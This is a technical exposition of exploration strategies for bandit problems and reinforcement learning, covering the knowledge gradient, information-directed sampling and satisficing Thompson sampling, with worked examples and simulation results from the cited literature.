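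The knowledge gradient can still stop too early when rewards are normally distributed, even though it stays above zero. Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 0, and an unknown arm's mean reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each pull of the unknown arm has noise with a standard deviation of 10. One pull has a knowledge gradient of about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, so an agent using the rule would try the arm only if more than 10²⁵ rounds remained. A hundred pulls together would lower expected reward by 100 while they were made, but raise it by about 0.025 in each later round, so the gain would make up for the loss after roughly 4,000 later rounds.

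*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies the consequences for ranking and selection. It finds that an experimenter with many alternatives that look identical beforehand often does better to ignore some completely than to divide the budget equally. The two-armed example shows why when it is extended to ten unknown arms like the second one, each with p = 0.2, and the agent can make ten pulls before it decides. If it pulls each unknown arm once, no result can raise any arm's estimated value above the known arm's 1/2, so the ten pulls are worth nothing. If it pulls five of them twice each and ignores the other five, the chance that at least one arm succeeds twice is 59%, and the ten pulls are worth 0.057 per later round.

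### Choosing the worse and better-known arm

Edwards and colleagues found that the knowledge gradient can make an agent explore the wrong arm, as well as explore too little. They call an arm dominated if another arm has a higher expected reward and the agent has less evidence about that other arm. Pulling a dominated arm makes no sense as exploitation or as exploration, and an agent that follows the Gittins index never does it.

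Suppose two treatments start with the uniform prior from the earlier medical example. Treatment A has failed once, so its expected success rate is 1/3, and treatment B has failed twice, so its expected success rate is 1/4. A has the higher expected rate, and its true rate is also more uncertain.

- If the agent tries A and it fails again, A's expected rate falls to 1/4, level with B. The agent has no reason to switch, so the knowledge gradient of A is zero.
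- If the agent tries B and it succeeds, B's expected rate rises to 2/5, above A's. This happens with probability 1/4 and improves the best estimate by 1/15, so the knowledge gradient of B is 1/60.

With a discount factor of 0.9, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.40, so the agent tries B. It makes this mistake at any discount factor above 5/6. This happens because the rule values information from the leading arm only if a failure would drop that arm's estimate below another's, and information from a trailing arm only if a success would raise its estimate above the leader's. When success rates are low, a success moves an estimate further than a failure does, so the rule favours the trailing arm.

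If B then succeeds, the agent makes a second mistake by switching to A. B now leads, at 2/5, and one failure would only bring it level with A, so B's knowledge gradient is zero. A success for A would raise A to 1/2, giving A a score of 0.63 against 0.40 for B. Berry and Fristedt had proved that an optimal agent in such a problem never has reason to leave a treatment right after it succeeds.

Edwards and colleagues measured the loss in reward using simulated bandits with two and ten arms, drawing each arm's true average from the agent's prior. They calculated the results exactly for two-armed problems in which each arm succeeds or fails, and ran 160,000 simulations for each of the other problems. In the first experiment, all priors were uniform and discount factors ranged from 0.9 to 0.99. With two arms, a greedy agent that ignored the value of information earned 0.64% to 1.77% less than the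 Gittins policy, and the knowledge gradient lost less than the greedy agent. Thompson sampling lost 1.3% to 4% with two arms and 6% to 15% with ten, because it keeps exploring for longer than discounted rewards justify.

With a discount factor of 0.98 and priors that favoured low success rates, the knowledge gradient became worse than the greedy rule, which places no value on information. Edwards and colleagues point out that low rates are normal in web advertising and direct mail, where most people don't respond. Much of the loss came from dominated choices, which were rare with uniform priors and ten arms because some arm usually had an expected rate above one half.

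With normally distributed rewards, the knowledge gradient never selects a dominated arm, which may explain why the fault did not appear in the earlier tests. Edwards and colleagues also questioned those tests because the approximation to the Gittins index that Ryzhov and colleagues had used for comparison performed badly in some conditions, losing more than 38% of the optimal return in one. Matching it was therefore less impressive than it had seemed.

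### Repairs, and what they leave unrepaired

Two faults need repair. The rule misjudges the leading arm, and it ignores information that becomes useful only in combination.

Edwards and colleagues tested three changes to fix the first fault. The simplest forbids dominated choices. The second credits the leading arm for good news, using the same margin as for its rival. The third replaces the score with an index for each arm, defined like the Gittins index except that the agent can learn from only one pull. All three prevent dominated choices, except in borderline cases under the second. With exponentially distributed rewards, all three beat the original rule, and the index did best, narrowly ahead of the second change.

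The index version is still short-sighted. For an untried treatment with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.5, its index is 0.556, close to the Gittins index of 0.559. At a discount factor of 0.9, its index is 0.636, while the Gittins index is 0.703. However patient the agent is, the index can't exceed 0.667, because one success can't raise the estimate above that. An agent with a familiar treatment that works 70% of the time will therefore never try the new one. Edwards and colleagues also found in simulations that the index version performed strongly at lower discount factors and less well at higher ones. None of the three changes helps with Russo and Van Roy's two arms at p = 0.2.

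Frazier and Powell address the second fault with a rule called KG(*). For each number of times it could pull the same arm, the agent divides the total value by the number of pulls, then uses the number with the highest average. At p = 0.2 the best number is two, with an average of 1/128 per pull for each later round, and the agent tries the second arm if at least 20 rounds remain. In their summary, Frazier and Powell report good results where returns increase strongly at the start.

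Using correlations between arms to calculate the knowledge gradient does not always improve performance. Ryzhov and colleagues reported that their rule outperformed many others when beliefs were correlated. But Edwards and colleagues ran 40,000 simulations with ten related arms, and an agent that used the correlations both to update its beliefs and to calculate the knowledge gradient did clearly worse than one that used them only to update its beliefs. Edwards and colleagues could not explain the difference.

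*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* smooths the knowledge gradient and uses the result to set the probability of choosing each arm, so every arm always has some chance of being chosen. Under conditions that include bounded rewards, the agent's uncertainty is certain to shrink to zero. The drawback is that the agent never entirely stops exploring.

Observations that are useful only together don't always come from repeated pulls of one arm. Russo and Van Roy describe a search for the one good item among, say, 1,024. In each round the agent can pick any group of items, earning 1 divided by the size of the group if the good item is in it and nothing otherwise. It can instead take a sure 1/2 without searching. Once it knows the good item, it can pick that item alone and earn 1 per round.

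Picking half the items would cut the candidates to 512. But the agent would still prefer the sure 1/2 in the next round whatever the result, so the knowledge gradient of this test is zero. Only a test that might identify the good item at once has a positive value, and such tests usually eliminate one item at a time. With a long enough horizon, the agent works through the items and needs about 512 tests on average. The results are noiseless, so repeating a test adds nothing and KG(*) makes the same choices.

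With 500 rounds, testing one item scores about 0.24, so the agent never searches. It takes the sure 1/2 in every round and earns 250. An agent that halved the candidates with each test would identify the good item after ten tests and earn about 491. Information-directed sampling selects these halving tests because it measures how much a test reveals about which item is best, even if the agent's next choice would stay the same.

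## Information-directed sampling: learning which action is best, not how the world works

In a search for one good item among 1,024, testing a single item and testing half the items have the same expected reward, 1/1,024. Testing one item lowers the agent's uncertainty about which item is good by 0.011 bits on average, while testing half lowers it by a full bit. Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, compares what each action reveals about the best action with the reward that action gives up. Villemonteix and colleagues, and Hennig and Schuler, had already chosen measurements by how much they would reveal about the best option, but only where the goal was to find that option and reward along the way didn't matter.

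### Squared regret per bit

Let A* be the action with the highest average reward in the true environment. The agent does not know A*, but its posterior gives each action a probability of being A*. For each action a, the agent calculates two numbers:

- Δ(a) is the expected regret, or how much less reward the agent expects from a than from A*.
- g(a) is the information gain, or how much the agent expects the entropy of A* to fall once it sees the result of a.

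The agent then considers every way of assigning probabilities to the actions. Each assignment π has an average regret Δ(π) and an average information gain g(π), and its information ratio is

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

The agent draws its next action from the assignment with the lowest ratio, and recalculates after each observation. An action scores well if it gives up little expected reward or reveals a lot about A*. Anything else the agent might learn from the action does not affect its score. Once the agent knows A*, it takes A*.

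The agent has to randomise because a deterministic rule that depends only on the posterior can get stuck on one arm, as the two-armed problem in the last section showed. When the second arm has a 0.2 chance of being good, pulling the known arm has an expected regret of 0.05 and gives no information. Pulling the second arm has an expected regret of 0.2 and gives 0.123 bits. If the agent pulls the second arm with probability q, the ratio of squared expected regret to information gained is (0.05 + 0.15q)² / (0.123q), which is lowest at q = 1/3.

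More generally, for any chance p below 1/3 that the second arm is good, q is p / (1 − 2p). This shrinks with p but never reaches zero, so the agent never abandons the arm permanently. If the arm is bad, the agent tries it roughly four more times each time the number of rounds grows tenfold, and loses 1/4 per try. The knowledge-gradient agent's expected loss in the same problem grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

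If the agent divided plain regret, rather than squared regret, by information, the known arm would never improve the ratio, and the agent would pull the second arm in every round, however unlikely that arm was to be good.

Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to randomise over more than two actions. Each action can be drawn as a point on a graph of regret against information. Mixtures of actions fill the polygon between these points, and the lowest ratio lies on the polygon's boundary, where each edge joins two actions. A computer can therefore find the best mixture by checking the actions in pairs.

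### A finite budget of information

Russo and Van Roy's main theorem limits the agent's expected regret. Let H(A*) be the entropy of the best action under the prior, measured with natural logarithms, so that one bit is 0.69 units. If the information ratio never exceeds some number λ, then over T rounds

expected regret ≤ √(λ × H(A*) × T)

The proof has three steps:

1. The information gain in each round is the expected fall in the entropy of A*. Entropy can't go below zero, so the expected falls can't add up to more than H(A*), however long the task lasts.
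2. Because the ratio is at most λ, the expected regret in any round is at most the square root of λ times that round's information gain. The agent accepts a large loss only when it expects to learn a lot about A*.
3. A sum of square roots is largest when the total is spread evenly. With an information gain of H(A*) / T in every round, the regret adds up to T × √(λ × H(A*) / T), which is the bound.

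If rewards vary by no more than 1, a λ of half the number of actions is always large enough. If each action also reveals the reward that every other action would have given, 1/2 is enough. When each action has d known features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, d/2 is enough. With ten actions that are equally likely to be best and 1,000 rounds, H(A*) is 2.3, so the bound is 107 in general and 34 if each action reveals the rewards of all the others.

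The first step limits how many bits the agent can learn, but not how long it can take to learn them. The agent can spread the last fraction of a bit over indefinitely many rounds, so the regret bound still grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T. The bound on average regret per round nevertheless falls, from 0.107 after 1,000 rounds to about 0.011 after 100,000.

The budget is also an average under the agent's own prior, so the agent can need to learn more than the budget if it has a lucky or unlucky run or if its prior is wrong. In the two-armed problem, for example, one success on the second arm raises the probability that this arm is good from 0.2 to 0.43, which increases the entropy of A* from 0.72 bits to 0.99.

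The theorem covers any rule whose ratio stays below λ, including Thompson sampling. Information-directed sampling has the lowest ratio by construction, but the values of λ above come from Russo and Van Roy's earlier analysis of Thompson sampling. The two rules therefore have the same guarantee in those general classes of problem, though they differ in particular problems.

### An arm worth pulling only for what it reveals

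Russo and Van Roy construct one such problem with a revealing action. One of 100 candidate arms gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. The agent initially assigns each candidate the same probability of being the good arm. An extra arm gives a reward of 1 / (2θ), where θ is the number of the good arm. This reward is at most 1/2, so the extra arm is never the best choice, but pulling it once identifies the good arm.

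Thompson sampling never pulls the extra arm, because that arm has no chance of being the best. It tries the candidates one at a time and makes 49.5 wrong tries on average, each losing a reward of 1. Upper-confidence-bound rules also never pull the extra arm, because an arm that the agent knows to be inferior never has the highest upper bound.

| First pull | Expected regret | Information about the best arm | Information ratio |
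|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 candidates | 0.990 | 0.081 bits | 12.1 |
| The extra arm | 0.974 | 6.64 bits | 0.14 |

Information-directed sampling pulls the extra arm once and the good arm from then on, for a total expected loss of 0.974. Both agents learn the same 6.64 bits, but Thompson sampling loses about 7.5 units of reward per bit, compared with 0.15 for information-directed sampling.

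This example doesn't distinguish information-directed sampling from every other rule. The knowledge gradient also assigns value to the extra arm, because a single pull changes the agent's next choice.

### The best action and the whole environment

An agent could instead measure how much an action reveals about the entire environment. In the revealing-action problem this makes no difference, because an agent that knows the good arm knows the whole environment. In general, the environment determines which action is best, so the entropy of the best action is at most the entropy of the environment and may be far smaller.

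Russo and Van Roy show that the total information an agent can gain about the environment is also limited. If the number of possible environments is finite and the agent uses information gain about the whole environment in the ratio, the same regret bound holds with the entropy of the environment in place of H(A*). This entropy is the limit on information-gain bonuses discussed earlier.

The limit disappears in ordinary problems. If ten treatments have unknown success rates anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent needs infinitely many bits to specify those rates exactly, but only 3.3 bits to specify which treatment is best. Lu and colleagues point out that the entropy of the environment is typically infinite when the possible environments form a continuum. An agent that gathers information indiscriminately may therefore spend its whole lifetime on facts that don't matter to its task, a problem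 they call the "curse of curiosity."

Russo and Van Roy illustrate the waste with a shop that can display any selection from its range. A customer picks her favourite product from the selection and reports how much she likes it. Her favourite in the whole range is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, but the shop doesn't know her ranking. Displaying everything is the best action for every possible ranking, so H(A*) is zero and information-directed sampling has nothing to learn. It displays the full range every time and loses no reward.

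With 100 products, however, the entropy of the environment is 525 bits, because the products can be ranked in 100! orders. Suppose another agent maximises expected reward plus 0.2 times its information gain about the ranking, measured in nats. In the first period it displays everything and discovers her favourite. After that, displaying everything again reveals nothing new, but withholding the products whose rank it already knows reveals the next one. The table compares these two options, as Russo and Van Roy do.

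| Period | Reward without the known products | Bonus for learning the next rank | Total | Total for the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.919 | 1.419 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.913 | 1.113 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.902 | 1.002 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.900 | 0.991 | 1 |

The agent withholds the customer's favourite products in periods 2 to 10 and loses about 7.1 in total. By then it has learned 66 of the 525 bits, none of which could have improved its choice. It stops in period 11 only because its losses have grown large enough to outweigh the bonus. If the weight on information were 1 instead of 0.2, it would continue until period 98 and lose about 93.

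### Performance in ordinary bandits

Russo and Van Roy designed these examples to expose the weaknesses of other methods. They also compared the methods by simulation on standard bandits, where Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules already do well. The first two experiments each had ten arms and ran for 1,000 rounds. In the first, the arms succeeded or failed, with uniform priors, and in the second, rewards were normally distributed. The third experiment had 30 actions whose average rewards depended on five features.

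The experiments mostly used a variance-based version of the rule because it is faster. This version replaces the information gain with a measure of how much an arm's expected reward varies depending on which arm is best. In the first experiment, which also tested the exact rule, average regret was 18.0 for the exact rule and 18.1 for the variance-based version.

| Rule | Success-or-failure arms | Normally distributed arms | Arms described by features |
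|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling (variance-based) | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG(*) | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

In all three experiments, information-directed sampling beat Thompson sampling and Bayes UCB, an upper-confidence-bound rule that sets its bound at a posterior percentile that rises over time. Its regret in the first experiment was about a sixth of the theoretical limit of 107. But KG(*), which takes into account how many rounds remain, did better with normally distributed arms. So did another upper-confidence-bound rule, with a regret of 53.8, after Russo and Van Roy had tuned it on that same problem.

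Average regret does not show how the methods differ in risk. With normally distributed arms, the median regret of information-directed sampling was 39, compared with 62 for Thompson sampling. But in the worst 5% of runs its regret exceeded 158, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling. We would expect this pattern from an agent that explores less and occasionally settles on the wrong arm for a long time. The pattern is stronger for the knowledge gradient, whose regret in the first experiment was below 0.7 in the best tenth of runs and above 159 in the worst tenth.

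Knowing the horizon helps most when it is short. With normally distributed arms and ten rounds, the knowledge gradient had a regret of 9.2 and information-directed sampling 9.8. At 2,000 rounds, their regrets were 80.0 and 68.4, respectively.

Information-directed sampling also takes much more computation than Thompson sampling. With ten success-or-failure arms, its exact version took 0.011 seconds per decision, compared with 0.000025 seconds for Thompson sampling. With 70 arms, the exact version took 0.19 seconds, which is fast enough for a clinical trial but probably too slow for a busy website.

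### Exploring for ever, but less and less

Russo and Van Roy left open whether their rule achieves the lowest possible regret in the very long run. For bandits with independent arms, Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that the regret of any rule that works reasonably well in every environment must eventually grow at least as fast as a constant times the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a simulation with three arms and 10,000 rounds, the regret of information-directed sampling appeared to grow at this rate, but Russo and Van Roy were able to run it only 200 times.

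Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) that a modified rule asymptotically reaches the lower limit on regret in problems where each action's average reward is a weighted sum of known features. That limit is c* × log n after n rounds, where c* is the lowest regret from any mixture of actions that gives enough evidence to rule out every environment in which a different action would be best. The mixture may include actions the agent knows are inferior. Lattimore and Szepesvári had shown in 2017 that Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules don't reach the limit in these problems.

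The modified rule has no prior, so it has no entropy budget either. It estimates regret and information from the data, and it has an explicit test for when to stop exploring:

- The agent finds the environment closest to its current estimate in which some other action would be best.
- If the data count strongly enough against that environment, the agent takes its favourite action and ignores the resulting observation.
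- Otherwise it draws an action from the mixture with the lowest information ratio and learns from the result.

The evidence the test requires grows slowly over time, so an agent that has stopped exploring will later start again, gather more evidence and stop again. Exploration never stops for good, but the number of exploratory rounds grows only as a power of log n, so their share of all rounds shrinks toward zero.

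Besides the long-run result, Kirschner and colleagues prove that worst-case regret grows no faster than √n × log n for a fixed number of features. All their long-run guarantees assume that a single action is best. When the next-best action is nearly as good, the long-run guarantee may take an extremely long time to become informative, because the remaining terms in the bound can grow exponentially as the gap between the two actions shrinks.

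### Delayed information, discounting and single-use options

In a bandit problem, the agent sees the result of an action immediately. In other problems, it may have to travel before it can learn anything. The caterpillar's walk to the bush, for example, provides no information itself, so a rule that counts only the information from a single step assigns no value to starting the walk.

Lu and colleagues extend the information ratio to such problems by measuring what the agent learns over several steps and dividing by the number of steps. Measured over two steps, the caterpillar's trip yields 0.47 bits, or 0.23 bits per step. They also replace the reward lost in one round, in the numerator, with the square of the expected long-term return the agent gives up by taking this action instead of the best one.

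Their regret bound has the same form as before and holds for any chosen number of steps. It requires that the agent's uncertainty about what it is trying to learn never increases on average. An agent with limited memory can violate this condition by forgetting. The bound doesn't give an easy way to compute the best policy. In 2022 Hao and Lattimore proved regret bounds for several versions of information-directed sampling in Markov decision processes. One version learns about the whole environment, and another needs less computation and adds reward and information instead of using their ratio.

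Discounting requires another change, because an impatient agent should pay less for information. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, replace the information gain with

(1 − γ) × current entropy + γ × expected fall in entropy

The first term is the same for every action. When γ is small, this term dominates, so the agent mostly minimises immediate regret. As γ approaches 1, the measure becomes the original information gain. An additional parameter, α, makes the agent greedy at α = 1 and increasingly willing to explore as α approaches 0. The squared-regret ratio corresponds to α = 1/2.

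Hirling and colleagues tested this rule on bandits with two coins and two possible environments, which are simple enough to solve exactly, and compared it with the optimal policy. In one case the coins are mirror images, and tossing either teaches the agent the same amount, so it never has to give up reward to learn. Its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. In the other case one coin is fair and the other is biased in an unknown direction, as in the two-armed problem on which the knowledge gradient failed. Here the regret of information-directed sampling grows with the logarithm of the horizon.

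The budget also changes when the agent can use each option only once. A chemist looking for good reaction conditions gains nothing by finding the same ones twice, so one best answer is not enough. Xu, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery*, therefore measure information about the best T remaining options, where T is the number of experiments left. The entropy of the ranked top ten out of 1,000 options can be almost 100 bits, compared with 10 bits for the single best.

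Xu and colleagues prove that with n experiments and at least n² options that have nothing in common, every algorithm has some prior under which its regret grows in proportion to n. Their agent avoids this by using a model of how similar options behave. On real chemical data, it found about 20% more plausible reaction conditions than random choice and simple rules adapted from bandits.

### When the best action hardly matters

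Knowing which action is best may be worth very little, and information-directed sampling only partly accounts for this. Suppose the second arm in the two-armed problem succeeds with probability 0.501 if it is good and 0.499 if it is bad, instead of 0.75 and 0.25. With a 0.2 chance that the arm is good, the value of perfect information falls from 0.05 to 0.0002 per round, but the entropy of the best action is still 0.72 bits.

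The agent's behavior doesn't change either. Its expected regret is now 0.0002 for the known arm and 0.0008 for the second, both 250 times smaller than before. This scales the ratio of every mixture by the same factor, so the agent still pulls the second arm with probability 1/3. It has to continue for much longer, though, because each pull reveals over 60,000 times less about which arm is best.

The same calculation shows that the agent ignores the stakes. If every reward grew by the same factor, information would be worth more, but the agent would choose exactly the same probabilities. Howard's objection to measuring information in bits therefore still applies, although the agent now counts only bits about the best action. The squared regret in the numerator makes the agent compare the regret of different actions, but it never weighs the regret incurred by learning against the value of the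 answer over the rest of the task.

The lost reward is small in a single near-tie. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always used the known arm would lose an expected 0.2 successes, and information-directed sampling would lose about 0.4. The waste is more serious if the reward leaves out a downside of each observation, such as time, wear or harm to a patient. It also grows with the number of similar options. An agent trying to identify the best of 1,024 equally promising treatments with almost identical success rates must learn 10 bits of information, even if any of the treatments would be good enough. It can avoid most of that learning by looking for a good enough treatment instead.

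## Learning targets: agents that stop at a good enough answer

Suppose 1,000 treatments are equally likely to be the best and their success rates all lie within 0.001 of one another. Identifying the best one takes about 10 bits of information and adds at most one success per 1,000 patients. Collecting that information is also slow, because with success rates near one half, the agent would have to give each of two treatments to about 500,000 patients to reduce the standard error of the difference between them to 0.001. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.001 per patient needs no information, because any of the treatments is good enough.

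Whatever an agent sets out to learn is its learning target. Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling both take the best action as the target.

### Satisficing Thompson sampling

Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, proposed a version of Thompson sampling that targets a good enough action. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for a satisfactory option. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, illustrate the idea with a bandit that has a huge number of arms. Each arm has a fixed reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals it. Ordinary Thompson sampling almost never repeats an arm here, because some untried arm is almost certain to be better than all the arms it has tried. Its average reward is therefore only 0.5 per round while untried arms are plentiful.

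The satisficing agent has a tolerance D and looks for the first arm with a reward of at least 1 − D. With D = 0.05, it finds one after 20 tries on average. The entropy of this target is 5.7 bits regardless of the number of arms, whereas the entropy of the best arm grows without limit as arms are added.

When rewards are noisy, the agent can't be sure that an arm is good enough. In each round it takes three steps:

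1. For every arm it has tried, it draws a possible average reward from the posterior.
2. Among the arms whose drawn value is within D of the highest possible reward, it finds the one it tried earliest.
3. It pulls that arm, or an untried arm if no drawn value is high enough.

The agent therefore tries a new arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that no arm it has tried so far is good enough. When D is 0, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling.

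The table gives the exact loss in return for different tolerances in the noiseless problem, with unlimited arms and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that knew of an arm with a reward of 1 would have a total return of 100.

| Tolerance | Arms tried on average | Bits needed to identify the target | Total discounted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 50.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 8.1 | 25.4 |
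| 0.05 | 20 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.0 |

An agent that accepts anything does as badly as one that accepts only perfection. The best tolerance is 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent with this tolerance behaves exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent, because the Gittins index of an untried arm is 10/11. The prior and the discount factor determine the best tolerance in this problem. A more patient agent should have a lower tolerance, and with a discount factor of 0.9999 the best value is about 0.01. When this calculation is infeasible, a designer who sets a tolerance by hand is approximating it.

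Russo and Van Roy also tested a tolerance of 0.05 in simulations with 250 arms and 500 rounds, averaging the results across 5,000 runs. Regret per round fell much faster in the early rounds than under ordinary Thompson sampling, both with and without noise.

Their general bound on discounted regret has two terms:

regret ≤ D / (1 − γ) + √(Γ × I / (1 − γ²))

D is now the target's expected shortfall in reward, I is the information about the environment that the target requires, and Γ is a discounted average of the information ratio, measured against the target. A looser tolerance raises D and usually lowers I. How much I falls depends on how common good enough arms are. Russo and Van Roy construct problems with noisy arms in which any agent's regret relative to the target must grow as good enough arms become rarer.

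### Letting the agent compute its own target

The first arm within a fixed tolerance is easy to describe, but another target of the same quality may require less information. To find the cheapest one, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to work out how few bits a description needs if some error is acceptable. For each possible environment, their agent chooses the probability with which each action serves as the target. It makes these choices so as to minimise

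bits needed to identify the target + β × expected squared loss from using it

The loss is the difference in average reward between the best action and the target. The weight β sets the maximum number of bits the agent should learn for each unit of squared loss it avoids.

In the near-tie, aiming for the best treatment requires 10 bits of information and has no loss. Picking a treatment blindly requires no information and has a squared loss of at most 0.000001, so it scores better unless β is around 10 million or more. If the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a blind choice would have an average squared loss of about 1/3, and aiming for the best treatment would score better for any β above 30. This objective therefore depends on the size of the stakes in such cases, while information-directed sampling does not.

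Arumugam and Van Roy call their method Blahut-Arimoto satisficing Thompson sampling, after an algorithm from 1972 that computes the best compression. In each round:

1. The agent draws a set of possible environments from its posterior (64 in the experiments) and calculates every action's squared loss in each of them.
2. It begins with all actions equally likely to be the target in every environment.
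3. It averages each action's probability over the environments.
4. In each environment, it multiplies this average by 2 to the power of −β times the action's squared loss, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to 100 times.
5. It picks one of the environments at random, draws an action from that environment's probabilities, takes it and updates its posterior.

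Step 3 favours actions that do well in many environments, so the agent needs to learn less about which one it is in.

The agent recomputes the target in every round because its beliefs have changed. The objective no longer penalizes information the agent already has, so the agent may choose a more ambitious target as it learns. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the total information gained about all the targets is still, on average, no more than the agent would need to identify the best action. This is because the minimum of the objective falls on average by at least the information the agent gains about its current target, and it can't fall below zero.

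### Where the weight makes exploration stop

We can calculate exactly where such an agent stops in the two-armed problem from the earlier sections, where the second arm has a 0.2 chance of being good. Choosing the wrong arm loses 1/4 per round, so its squared loss is 1/16. With exact computation, the agent's target ignores the second arm once the odds that the arm is good are at most 2^(−β/16). Each failure divides these odds by three and each success triples them, so the agent gives up when failures outnumber successes by a margin that depends on β. The table assumes that the task has no end.

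| Weight β | Margin of failures at which the agent gives up | Average tries if the arm is bad | Chance of giving up if the arm is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 or less | never tries the arm | 0 | 100% |
| 48 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 64 | 2 | 4 | 11% |
| 96 | 3 | 6 | 3.7% |
| 160 | 6 | 12 | 0.14% |

Satiation is a design parameter here. Unlike information-directed sampling, this agent permanently stops trying the second arm at a point the designer chooses, so it has a fixed chance of making a permanent mistake. At β = 64, the expected loss from such mistakes is about 0.006 per round indefinitely, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never tries the arm.

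The regret guarantee needs a much larger weight. For a task of T rounds, Arumugam and Van Roy set β to T / Γ, where Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio. The regret is then at most

2√(Γ × T × I) + 2Tε

for every possible target at once, where I is the information that target requires and ε is the square root of its expected squared loss. The designer therefore doesn't have to know which target is best. For the two-armed problem with 1,000 rounds and the standard limit of Γ = 1, β comes to about 1,440 when information is in bits. The agent would then give up only after 56 more failures than successes, and it would almost certainly run out of rounds first. In practice it would behave like ordinary Thompson sampling. A smaller weight makes it stop sooner but weakens the guarantee.

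### Results on bandits

Arumugam and Van Roy tested the method on bandits with up to 250 arms, with average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one set of tests the arms succeeded or failed, and in the other their rewards had normally distributed noise. They ran each test with ten random seeds and a range of weights. With intermediate weights, the agent settled on a good but inferior arm in fewer rounds than it would have needed to find the best one. With some larger weights, it found the best arm with less regret than Thompson sampling, probably because a target can require fewer bits at the start and still eventually lead to the best arm.

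Some agents with small weights did well early on and then stopped improving, so Arumugam and Van Roy tried recalculating the weight, β, in every round as the inverse of the lowest achievable information ratio. This is meant to raise β once the agent has resolved most of its uncertainty. With 50 arms, it clearly helped the agent find the best arm when each reward was either a success or a failure, and helped slightly when rewards were normally distributed. However, the designer no longer controls where exploration stops under this method.

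Thompson sampling collects information inefficiently, so some of the benefit of computed targets might come from making up for its faults. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, tested this by combining computed targets with information-directed sampling. Their agent measures both regret and information gain relative to the target. They compared it with the earlier methods on 50 arms, again with ten runs each, and it learned more efficiently than the Thompson-sampling version, especially when a large β made the target demanding. But compared with ordinary information-directed sampling, a fixed β brought only small gains with success-or-failure arms and none with normally distributed rewards. Most of the improvement over Thompson sampling therefore seems to come from better exploration, at least when the aim is to find the best arm.

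The same paper compares computed targets with the "first arm within a tolerance" target, also on 50 arms. For a given loss, the computed targets required substantially fewer bits. This comparison covers only the targets at the start of learning, not the rewards the agents went on to earn. The method also needs more sampled environments to guarantee an accurate estimate of the required bits as the smallest possible loss shrinks, so the guarantee takes the most computation when arms are nearly tied and the choice between them matters least.

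### From bandits to tasks with many steps

In a Markov decision process the target is a whole policy, and computing the loss of each candidate policy in each possible environment is expensive. In 2021 Arumugam and Van Roy left this problem to future work. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later approach in which the agent's target is a simplified model of the environment. The loss is the largest squared error that the simplification causes in the value of any action in any state. Over K episodes of H steps, the regret has the bound

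√(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

where D is the expected loss the agent tolerates and R(D) is the fewest bits that achieve it. In episodes of ten steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the action values adds at most 0.22 per episode to the bound, out of a possible return of 10. The agent can leave out any detail of the environment that has little effect on these values.

Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, represent the agent's uncertainty about the optimal value function directly, which avoids planning with a model. They show that a neural-network agent can learn satisficing policies this way, though they describe their experiments as simple. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses learning targets as a device for proving regret bounds, but the algorithm it analyses,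 posterior sampling, still aims for the optimal policy.

### Bad settings and wrong priors

As β approaches zero, Arumugam and Van Roy's agent approaches choosing actions uniformly at random, because the objective no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Setting β very low therefore does not produce an agent that rests on a safe default. The designer also has to adjust β whenever the units of reward change. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the squared losses by 100, so the same β makes the agent far more demanding.

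A wrong prior can prevent the agent from ever stopping. Suppose the agent searching through unlimited arms believes that rewards range from 0 to 1, but no arm pays more than 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.05, it searches forever for an arm that pays at least 0.95. Its prior treats the range as certain and the arms as independent, so even a thousand arms with lower rewards don't change what it expects from the next one. The Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior and a discount factor of 0.99 also never stops, because it requires a reward of at least 0.909. With a tolerance of 0.2, the first agent would have stopped after nine tries on average.

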